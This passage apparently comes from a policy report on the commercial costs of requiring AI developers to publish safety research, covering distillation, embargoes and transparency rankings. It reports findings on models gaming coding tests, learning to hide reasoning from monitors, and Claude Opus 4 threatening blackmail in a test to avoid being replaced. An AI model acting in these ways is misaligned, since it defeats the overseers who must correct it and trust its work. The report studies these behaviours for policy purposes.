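Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that human feedback was not yet very important to anyone's profits, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method anyway. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there. One critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities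 as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success more to its chat format, its easy public access and how few people had noticed how good language models had become.

Both estimates are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. They also concern the speed of the whole field, while the question for a mandate is which company profits. A rival can have a method for years and get little from it. DeepMind's researchers helped write the 2017 paper, but OpenAI turned the method into a hugely popular product five years later. A few other companies had experimented with human feedback by then, but most began using it seriously only after ChatGPT showed its value.

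The training that teaches a model to refuse to help build a bomb also teaches it to follow a customer's instructions, so no redaction could have separated the safety use from the commercial one. But the developer could have published the method, its known failures and the instructions to the raters, and withheld the ratings, which are expensive to collect.

### Rewarding each step

A reward model for mathematics can score a solution by its final answer (outcome supervision) or score every step (process supervision). Safety researchers had a reason to prefer process supervision, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for correct answers may reach them by reasoning that people would reject.

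OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the chance that each step was correct, then multiplied the estimates to score the solution. A ten-step solution would score 60% if every step got 95%, but 18% if nine steps got 99% and one got 20%.

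For the test, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model chose the one it rated highest.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process supervision | 78.2% |
| Outcome supervision | 72.4% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |

OpenAI found that process supervision outperformed outcome supervision, 72.9% to 63.8%, on 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The comparison is not exact because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but smaller controlled experiments gave the same ranking. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. It released the training labels, so a rival could have downloaded them and started training at once.

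The public evidence that this work led to the reasoning models that followed is weak. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, explains that reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, but doesn't disclose whether OpenAI rewarded individual steps for being correct. It does rule out training the chain of thought to comply with company policy or please users, because a monitor needs to see the reasoning unaltered.

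DeepSeek was more open about its R1 model in January 2025. It listed process supervision among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a reasoning step and to judge whether one was correct, and R1's predecessors could learn to exploit a reward model that judged steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers and the use of a set format. Later that year it returned to judging the reasoning itself, with a mathematics model trained to grade whole proofs.

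A Chinese rival tried OpenAI's published safety method but left it out of the model that made the rival famous. The paper may have been more useful to competitors as a sign, more than a year before o1 came out, that OpenAI was investing heavily in mathematical reasoning.

### From induction heads to new designs

Interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its answers, is usually less directly useful in a product. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has introduced a Mrs Okafor, induction heads help the model write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

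Fu, Dao and colleagues used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to improve a competitor to the Transformer, the state-space model. A Transformer compares every word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. A state-space model keeps a running summary instead, which takes less computation for long texts, but existing versions were worse at language. The researchers tested both designs on a small task modelled on induction heads. The Transformer's comparison mechanism solved it every time, while the better of two existing state-space models solved it about 36% of the time.

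They then designed a new layer, H3, that also solved the task every time. A small language model that combined H3 with two ordinary Transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a pure Transformer of the same size. Mamba, a 2023 design that built on H3, was again tested on induction heads. AI21 Labs used Mamba layers in a model in 2024, and IBM used them in its Granite 4.0 models in 2025.

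Interpretability work did inform new architectures. Anthropic contributed a good test of what the older designs lacked, but the H3 team also used a similar memory task from 2016 and might well have found the weakness without Anthropic. The idea reached AI21's model two years after the induction heads paper, and by then a good deal of other engineering had gone into it.

A developer can also publish interpretability methods without revealing much about its own models. In 2025 Anthropic showed how to find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery, and use them to identify training data that would strengthen those traits. A rival could use this method to clean its own data. But Anthropic demonstrated it on open models from Alibaba and Meta, so outsiders could repeat the work and Anthropic didn't need to reveal how Claude is built.

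### Newer methods that also improve products

Many safety methods, including those for detecting cheating, have a commercial use. In 2025 OpenAI studied a model that learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that was given the model's chain of thought caught 95% of systematic cheating, compared with 60% for one that was given only its actions. Customers don't want code that merely appears to work, so a rival could use a similar monitor to find flawed training tasks and build a better coding model.

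Anthropic reported later that year that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. A rival could try this in an afternoon. Toner notes that valuable algorithmic secrets are often only a few sentences long, and this method is also so short that nobody could publish it without revealing the useful part. The rival would mainly get a safer model, but it would also benefit commercially because it could tolerate some flawed training tasks while it looked for them.

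Teaching a model to reason about safety rules can help sales more directly by reducing needless refusals, which customers would welcome. OpenAI reported that o1-preview answered safely in 93% of difficult tests with harmful requests, up from 71% for the older GPT-4o. It also complied with 93% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 91%. The two models differed in other ways, so the safety training may not explain the whole change.

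These methods give developers more control over what a model does, and customers pay for that control. The same applies to scalable oversight, research on supervising work that people struggle to check themselves. If a developer can tell whether a model has written a good legal argument or a sound proof, it can also train the model to write better ones. The competitive objection is therefore strongest for training and oversight methods.

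### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Distillation gives a rival a huge supply of examples from a better model, which a research paper rarely contains. The rival asks the stronger model questions, discards the bad answers and trains on the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner gives the example of Gemini Flash, which Google distils from larger models to make it cheaper and faster.

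A model can learn much more from the reasoning behind another model's answer than from the answer alone. If it sees just the reply "42" to a difficult problem, it can learn only that result, but if it also sees a thousand words of working, it can learn how to approach similar problems.

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It said that developers could monitor unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, but that it didn't want users to see reasoning it hadn't trained to be acceptable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning. He disliked the decision because, as a software developer, he wanted to see how the model reached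 its answers. OpenAI's safety and commercial reasons both favoured hiding the reasoning, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

American developers have since accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

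Some of these requests targeted Claude's reasoning, and others used Claude as a reward model to grade answers. Training one model on another's judgements is close to the idea behind Constitutional AI, which had been public for years. If Anthropic is right, the rival still wanted a model good enough to do the grading.

Anthropic named seven Chinese companies in September, after releasing *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on operations it had disrupted since December. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately comment. Anthropic also claimed that Alibaba used reasoning extracted from Claude to train three versions of its Qwen model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic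 acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, which had earlier denied building its models this way. In October The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their latest models heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a claim that remains unverified.

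Nobody has published the logs or training data that outsiders would need to check these accusations. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports, which would hold back its competitors. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who dismisses the charge against Alibaba as an attempt to slow China down and calls distillation a standard technique. He also had an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic put SenseTime on its own list less than three months later.

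Even so, Google has reported similar campaigns. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubts that this is the main reason they keep up. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters noted that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power.

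Distillation can work very quickly. Anthropic reported that within 24 hours of its releasing a new model, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. A company building a monitor from a published description would need far longer.

But this damage comes from selling access to a model, which a publication mandate would not change. A mandate would add to the damage only if it made developers release large amounts of model output with their papers. OpenAI's set of 75,000 labelled solutions was half the size of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. If a paper printed 1,000 chains of thought, that would be less than 1% of the DeepSeek total.

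The number of examples is an imperfect guide to their value to a competitor, though. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made an open model much better at competition mathematics by fine-tuning it on just 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning generated by one of Google's models. A thousand examples of a model planning to deceive its testers would do little to improve its mathematics. A developer could therefore publish transcripts of misbehaviour fairly safely while withholding those of excellent mathematics or programming.

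A developer could publish what it learned from its models' reasoning without publishing the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a limitation that should make monitoring more reliable. Other developers can use that finding without copying OpenAI's reasoning data. But to check it on OpenAI's own models, outsiders would need access to the raw text, which METR had in the companies' 2026 risk assessment.

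Protecting models against distillation can also make outside research harder. OpenAI treats attempts to extract a model's reasoning as a warning sign, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. A safety researcher with an ordinary account might send similar requests, and Toner expects efforts to stop distillation to catch some legitimate users. Giving approved researchers access would reduce the problem without exposing the reasoning to every competitor.

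### Results of dangerous-capability tests

A report that a model can help somebody break into a network does not explain how to build that model. A competitor learns how far ahead or behind it is, but it could often work that out by using the model once it was on sale. The finding matters more to governments and to companies with networks to defend.

Results from unreleased models are more sensitive. A rival can learn from them that something is possible months before anyone can buy it. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a model's family or of how a company divides its computing power could reveal the company's plans, including a new training run. News that a company was shifting much of its computing power to internal research might also push others to do the same. The researchers suggest giving such details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a short delay,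 or publishing only broad figures.

The testing technique can be more useful to a rival than the score. To find out the most damage a model could do, testers give it tools, let it make several attempts and refine their instructions. A set-up that improves a model's hacking may also improve its programming. The developer could report the score, the number of attempts and the effort spent on the test, but withhold the software that ran it. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the testers had tried hard enough, so an evaluator would have to check the software.

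### Accounts of incidents

An accident report has little technical value to a competitor unless it explains how the company builds its models. When an AI agent deletes a database or goes beyond its instructions, the useful lesson is usually about permissions and supervision. Rivals could apply that lesson immediately, which the public would probably want.

The account might still reveal what a company uses its agents for. Charnock and colleagues note that descriptions of internal use could expose a company's working methods or give rivals new ideas. A short description such as "writing code" or "generating training data" would avoid most of that risk. Embarrassment is the greater commercial harm, and redaction can't prevent it.

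Charnock and colleagues also point out that competitors could use a company's disclosures to excuse their own practices. If one company admits that people review few of the code changes its models make, another may argue that its own weak supervision is no worse. That would hurt safety more than it would hurt the company that made the disclosure.

### Tests that become training tasks

Test suites are more useful to a rival than the scores they produce. Developers now train models on many tasks that a computer can mark, and a test suite often supplies both the tasks and the marking program. A rival that downloaded 500 programming challenges built to measure hacking ability could start training a model on them the same day.

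Such material is evidently in demand. Anthropic said in its February statement that the aims of distillation include collecting answers and tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. According to Infobae, it has also accused Alibaba of using Claude to work on training environments.

A test suite that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests has less commercial value, but publishing it can make it unreliable as a test. Suppose a developer trains its model on all 500 requests in a published suite. The model may then refuse 99% of them but still help when someone words a request differently. Customers and regulators would think the model was safer than it is.

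The developer could publish 50 of the 500 tasks with the scoring rules, and let an evaluator run the other 450. Readers could judge whether the tasks were sensible, and a rival would get only a tenth of the tasks. The developer could release the rest once it had replaced the suite. Until then, researchers without access to the evaluator could not repeat the full test, which would be a loss for small university groups.

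### Evidence that a method fails

Publishing a failed experiment can save competitors time and money, just as drug companies can learn from their rivals' failed trials. Suppose a method would cost a rival $4 million to try and be worth $20 million if it worked. If the rival thinks the method has a 30% chance of working, it expects to gain $6 million − $4 million = $2 million, so it goes ahead. Reading about the failure might lower its estimate to 10%. It would then expect to lose $2 million, so it would drop the project and have $4 million to spend on something else.

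Publishing a failed method immediately saves rivals the effort of trying it, and a developer can't easily withhold that information without withholding the finding itself. But the saving is often small. DeepSeek voluntarily reported its disappointing experience with process supervision in the same paper that described its most important model, so it apparently saw little danger in sparing rivals the effort. A rival also has to judge whether the method failed for reasons that apply to its own models, and could wrongly abandon something that would have worked.

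Some failures are worth publishing even if they help rivals a good deal. OpenAI warned that punishing a model for bad thoughts may teach it to hide them. This warning could save another company months of work and stop it from making its own model harder to monitor. Keeping the result secret would protect a small lead by letting a competitor make a dangerous mistake.

### What helps attackers

Competitors and people who want to misuse a model look for different information. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A rival could adopt Constitutional AI from a published description, but the description generally reveals no specific weakness for an attacker to use. A jailbreak is valuable to an attacker, while a rival can do little with it except test its own model.

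The design of a monitor could help both competitors and attackers, since an attacker could look for what it misses. A competitor that distils a model is also an attacker. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new defences had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic can publish that figure safely, but a full description of the defences would help the companies it wants to keep out.

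A developer can usually publish details it withheld from attackers once it has fixed the weakness, whereas a commercial secret keeps its value until rivals catch up. If a company removes a passage to protect its lead, it shouldn't describe the redaction as a precaution against misuse, because readers couldn't tell when the reason no longer applied.

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases. Nobody has measured how much competitors gain from each type of finding.

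| Finding | Use to a competitor | Use to outside safety work | Use to an attacker | What could be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or oversight method | Often high; quick for simple methods, slower for complex ones | High: others can adopt and criticise it | Usually low | Code, human ratings and exact settings |
| Interpretability finding | Usually low and slow; sometimes helps with new designs | High | Usually low | Details of the developer's own model, if an open model can show the method |
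| Design of a monitor or other safeguard | Moderate: a rival could copy it | High | High | Detailed design and known gaps |
| Raw chains of thought | High for good reasoning in bulk; low for samples of misbehaviour | High for research on monitoring | Varies with the content | Most transcripts of successful mathematics and programming |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Low, but higher for unreleased models | High | Low without the test materials | Testing software, computing details and plans |
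| Test suite | Mixed: saves work and supplies training tasks | High: others can repeat the test | High if it contains working attacks or weapons knowledge | Most tasks and answers, with a sample left public |
| Account of an incident | Low, apart from the publisher's bad publicity | High | High until the developer fixes the weakness | Working methods, customer details and unfixed weaknesses |
| Evidence that a method fails | Moderate: saves time and money | High: others stop relying on the method | High if companies still use the method as a safeguard | Little, except working attacks |

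## What publishing costs and earns the developer that does it

A developer that publishes a useful method gives up its lead, which matters little if rivals would have had the method within a month but may matter a great deal if they would have needed two years. It also risks bad press. In return it may attract better researchers, win customers' trust and hear about its mistakes from outsiders. Whether the most open developer suffers for its openness depends on how large these losses and gains are, and there is hardly any direct evidence about most of them.

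### How long a secret lasts

A rival can learn a method by hiring someone who knows it. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and within a day lost John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

Methods also spread through conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked 20 experts how AI companies could protect their technical ideas (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). The experts thought that even a weak adversary could easily exploit careless staff and poor procedures. Some of the most important ideas are so short that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

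Rivals may also make the same discovery on their own. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. According to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI suggests that companies try harder once they know something is possible.

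OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months, and Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method. If so, even people inside a leading company can misjudge its lead.

Buck, a safety researcher outside the companies, guesses that joining one would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like to see a proper survey. He was judging the information's usefulness for making AI go well, not its commercial value to a competitor. He also hears a lot of gossip, so a company with fewer contacts might be further behind.

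His estimate is an average over several kinds of knowledge. He thinks insiders have the largest advantage in knowing how companies train models to be safe and what goes wrong when they do. For example, little is public about how the leading companies train a model's character. Safety methods may therefore stay secret for longer than 2.5 months, and a strict mandate would make companies publish these methods.

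### What the gap between models can tell us

Another way to estimate the lead is to compare closed models with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

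The size of the gap depends on what counts as catching up. It would be six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its later comparisons on particular skills, listed in *Open-weight models*, found longer gaps.

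| Evidence | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's guess | 2.5 months | Value of inside information to a well-connected safety researcher |
| Epoch's general comparison, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | How far open-weight models trail the best models overall |
| Epoch's hacking comparison, October 2026 | 6–7 months | How far they trail in cyber skills |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | About 7 months | How far they trail in visual and spatial reasoning |
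| AlphaFold 2 | 7 months | Time an academic team needed to nearly reproduce one system |
| Judgement of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Weeks to years | How long a single idea stays valuable |

A four-month gap between models does not mean that a typical secret lasts four months, because a model combines many methods with data and computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. A company with so much less computing power could know all of Anthropic's methods and still have a weaker model, in which case the gap would overstate how long the methods had stayed secret.

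The time competitors take to match a model's test scores can understate how long its developer's methods stay secret, because distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without learning how the developer trained it. A good monitor for catching cheating might also stay secret for years without affecting a model's test scores.

The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed too. An open-weight model's lag behind Claude is weak evidence of how soon OpenAI would discover one of Anthropic's safety methods.

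These estimates make it plausible that many useful methods would reach a capable rival within a year, but they don't support using one figure for every finding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an idea loses its value when somebody else discovers it or something better replaces it, and either can happen quickly or slowly.

### What an embargo would save

Suppose a developer has a method that rivals would need six months to develop themselves. Publishing it at once gives up the whole six-month lead. If the developer waits four months, it gives up only the last two, but outside safety researchers also get the method four months later.

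In general, a developer with a lead of L months that waits E months before publishing gives up L − E months of that lead, or nothing if E is larger than L.

| Time rivals would need | Lead lost if published at once | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

A regulator would have to choose the length of the embargo without knowing L. Suppose rivals would discover half of all methods in two months and the other half in ten. The average is still six months, but with a four-month embargo the developer loses no lead time on the first half and six months on the second. Its average loss is three months, rather than the two it would lose if every lead were six months. An embargo based on the average lead therefore protects developers less than it seems to, because the extra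 embargo time on short leads doesn't offset the time lost on long ones.

But rivals can't use a method on the day they read about it. They may have to test it and start a new training run, which takes three months in one of Epoch AI's examples. If rivals needed two months to put the method to work, publishing at once would shorten the developer's six-month lead by four months, and publishing after a four-month embargo wouldn't shorten it at all. If the embargo ran from the date of the finding, the developer could spend much of it writing the paper, which it would have to do anyway.

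The delay could be serious for safety. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models take about four months to get close to the frontier. If a company held back a safeguard for that long, other developers could release models about as capable as today's best before they could read about it. Buck and Anders expect delays to matter more if AI progress speeds up, because being two months behind could then make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

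An embargo therefore suits a method that rivals would copy more than it suits a warning about a danger. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published test results for Mythos one month after it began using the model internally. A longer wait would have protected little of the company's technology and left outsiders unaware of what the model could do. DeepMind's six-month embargo would protect the whole lead in the first example, but that is a long time to delay a warning.

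### The blackmail headlines

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test. The testers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and let it read the company's emails. It learned from them that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had left it few ways to avoid replacement, and it often threatened to reveal the affair.

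The story spread widely, and some headlines said the model resorted to blackmail but didn't mention that this happened in a test. On a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader complained of seeing many articles that vilified Claude. The reader thought it sad that Anthropic was suffering for being the only company to publish such research openly.

Another reader thought the criticism was fair because they believed Anthropic had presented Claude's habit of reporting its users to the authorities as a desirable feature. A third replied by quoting the system card, where such behaviour was listed as one of several "concerning extremes". So even readers who follow the field closely can mistake an admission for a boast, and a company can't fully prevent this by wording its report carefully.

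A month later Anthropic published a similar experiment on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. Other developers' models had the same problem, but most people had first heard of it as a story about Claude. If every developer had been required to run the same test in May and publish the results, the first headlines might have been about the whole industry.

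No published study appears to have measured whether Anthropic lost customers because of the coverage. Anthropic disclosed the blackmail on the day it launched Claude Opus 4, so any customers it lost over the headlines would be hard to separate from those it gained with a better model. The effect of the June experiment would be easier to measure because no new model came out with it, but only Anthropic and its competitors have the sales figures.

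Anthropic kept growing despite the coverage. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) described it as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue, a year's income at the current rate, at more than $65 billion by August 2026. The paper links this growth to coding and to tasks that models carry out on their own. Anthropic's success shows that a company can publish embarrassing findings and still prosper. It isn't evidence that publishing them helped, because Anthropic might have grown just as fast, or faster, if it had kept quiet about the blackmail.

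There is also no sign that regulators punished Anthropic for its candour. The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois base their duties on the size of the model and the company, so they also bind Anthropic's large competitors. Stories about results like those of the blackmail test may have made legislators more willing to act, but nobody has shown that they did.

The disclosures may even have improved Anthropic's standing with people who follow AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies partly on transparency. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The score also covers governance and risk assessment, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic gained by publishing.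 It is also unclear how many customers follow the index.

### Whether openness attracts researchers

Many scientists want to publish, and some will accept less money for a job that lets them. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that each young biologist had received. Comparing offers across scientists could hide the trade-off, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern found that employers who let their scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower pay.

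AI companies probably wouldn't save much money by offering researchers the freedom to publish in exchange for lower pay. Epoch puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at roughly $350,000 a year. If 1,000 researchers each gave up a tenth of that, their employer would save $35 million, or about 0.05% of Anthropic's recurring revenue. The larger benefit would be hiring people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

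Nolan reports figures that seem to support this. Zeki, a data company, counted how many researchers and advanced engineers each developer hired for every one who left. At DeepMind the figure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline at DeepMind coincided with its tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

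But a company that is growing quickly will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more loyal than other companies' staff. Suppose a tenth of the researchers at each company leave every year. A company that starts the year with 100 researchers and grows by 27% must hire 37 people, 10 to replace those who leave and 27 to grow, which is 3.7 hires for each departure. A company that starts with 100 and grows by 152% must hire 162 people, or 16.2 for each departure.

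| Company | Hires per departure, from Zeki | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure if a tenth of staff left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 10.7 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | 27% | 3.7 |

Growth alone would put the three companies in the same order. Anthropic does better than the last column predicts and the other two do worse, so its staff may well be more likely to stay. The comparison is too rough to show how much more likely, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios come from a single year or quarter. A company also has to be attractive to grow this fast.

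Even if Anthropic's staff are more loyal, publication may not be the reason. Current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other explanations for the departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly asked to build products. DeepMind could end its embargo and still have all these problems. OpenAI has grown quickly despite keeping much of its safety work unpublished.

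The data also have limits. Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies using public information, and Nolan warns that this may miss some staff. The figures cover every kind of AI research, but safety researchers may care more than others about being able to publish. DeepMind's ratio is given only for 2023 and 2026, so readers can't tell whether it fell faster after the embargo began.

The best evidence that publication rules can drive a safety researcher away is Carlini's account of leaving DeepMind. He wrote that he had managed to publish there only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say". Freedom to publish mattered a great deal to him, but he wanted to work at a company that trained large models, so he decided against a university post, where he could presumably have published whatever he liked. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence powerful models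 before their release.

A uniform rule would reduce this advantage. If DeepMind and OpenAI had to publish their safety research too, a researcher like Carlini would have less reason to prefer Anthropic. Together, the companies might attract more people from universities, but the one that is already most open would probably gain the least.

### Trust and correction

Some safety findings are useful to business customers. A bank that lets a model write its software needs to know how often the model fakes test results or deletes files. A developer that publishes this information might win the bank's contract over one that doesn't.

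The bank has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a worldwide disaster, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm and would benefit from a careful developer's precautions even if it bought its model from another company. Some failures worry both the bank and the public, such as a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for tasks nobody gave it. But customers will tend to reward research on everyday reliability more than research on catastrophes.

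Customers also have more reason to reward published results than published methods. A customer can consider a monitor's success rate when choosing a developer, but once rivals have copied the monitor, its inventor keeps only the credit for being first.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., Stanford CRFM, 2025) offers indirect evidence that business customers value openness. It scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. On the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, the four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine. They may disclose more because their customers ask for it, or disclosure may harm them less, since IBM and AI21 Labs are not competing to build the most capable model. Amazon also sells mainly to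 businesses, but it competes more directly with the frontier developers and scored in the middle.

Publication can also bring a developer free criticism. An outsider may notice that a test was too easy, or that a monitor misses an obvious trick, before the mistake does any harm. But outsiders need enough detail to do this, and Wan et al. and Vishwarupe et al. both found that companies often reveal too little about their risk tests for anybody to repeat them. A developer that adds code and data will get more useful criticism but also give rivals more to copy.

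An evaluator working inside the company can also provide that criticism, as METR did at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have counted how many errors outsiders have found in developers' safety research, or estimated how much the developers would have lost by missing them.

### Whether the more transparent companies do worse

If openness seriously hurt companies commercially, one might expect the most transparent ones to be falling behind. The 2025 transparency index scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models, risk tests and effects on society, and the average was about 41.

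| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The companies with the most capable models mostly score in the middle of the index. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI got 14 despite having plenty of money and computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. That fits the argument that openness benefits a developer only up to a point, though the index has no data on revenue or market share to test it.

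The six companies included in every edition show no clear pattern over time either. OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to fifth or sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from the lower half to second, and both grew enormously in those years. Meta fell from first place to near the bottom, but secrecy doesn't appear to have given it an advantage over Anthropic.

Anthropic moved up the index mainly because others became more secretive. Its score fell by 5 points between 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's fell by 14 and Meta's by 29. Part of each fall may be because the index's organisers changed the questions and made some of them harder. Anthropic also stopped preparing its own report for the index, so the organisers gathered the information themselves. Even so, it disclosed some things that OpenAI didn't, and everything that OpenAI did except a reward scheme for people who report flaws in its models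 and a policy on how long it keeps users' data.

The index is also a poor measure of openness about safety research. A company gains points for describing its energy use, its training data and its largest government contracts, none of which a safety mandate would necessarily cover. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to disclose enough about its training data for outsiders to replicate them. IBM gave up real secrecy, but that shows little about whether it would lose business by publishing how its safety monitors work. By late 2026, developers had also replaced most of the models in the index, which included Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

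A better test would follow one company before and after it changed its publication policy, and compare its sales, job applications and lead over rivals with those of companies that kept their policies the same. DeepMind's 2025 embargo would be an obvious case to study, but Google has most of the figures and hasn't published them.

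## What compulsory disclosure did in other industries

Drug companies, pesticide makers, inventors and self-driving car companies also feared that disclosure would help their rivals, but governments required some of it anyway. For some of these industries, there are better figures than Google's. The rules limited the harm in different ways, including delays, payments, exclusive rights and claims of confidentiality.

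### Drug trials

Drug companies test new products on people in three phases, and the second, Phase II, usually gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works. Only about 16% of the projects that enter Phase II win American approval. A rival would like to know which disease the company is working on, which biological mechanism its drug uses and whether the trial failed. Companies objected most to reporting results for drugs that were not yet on sale.

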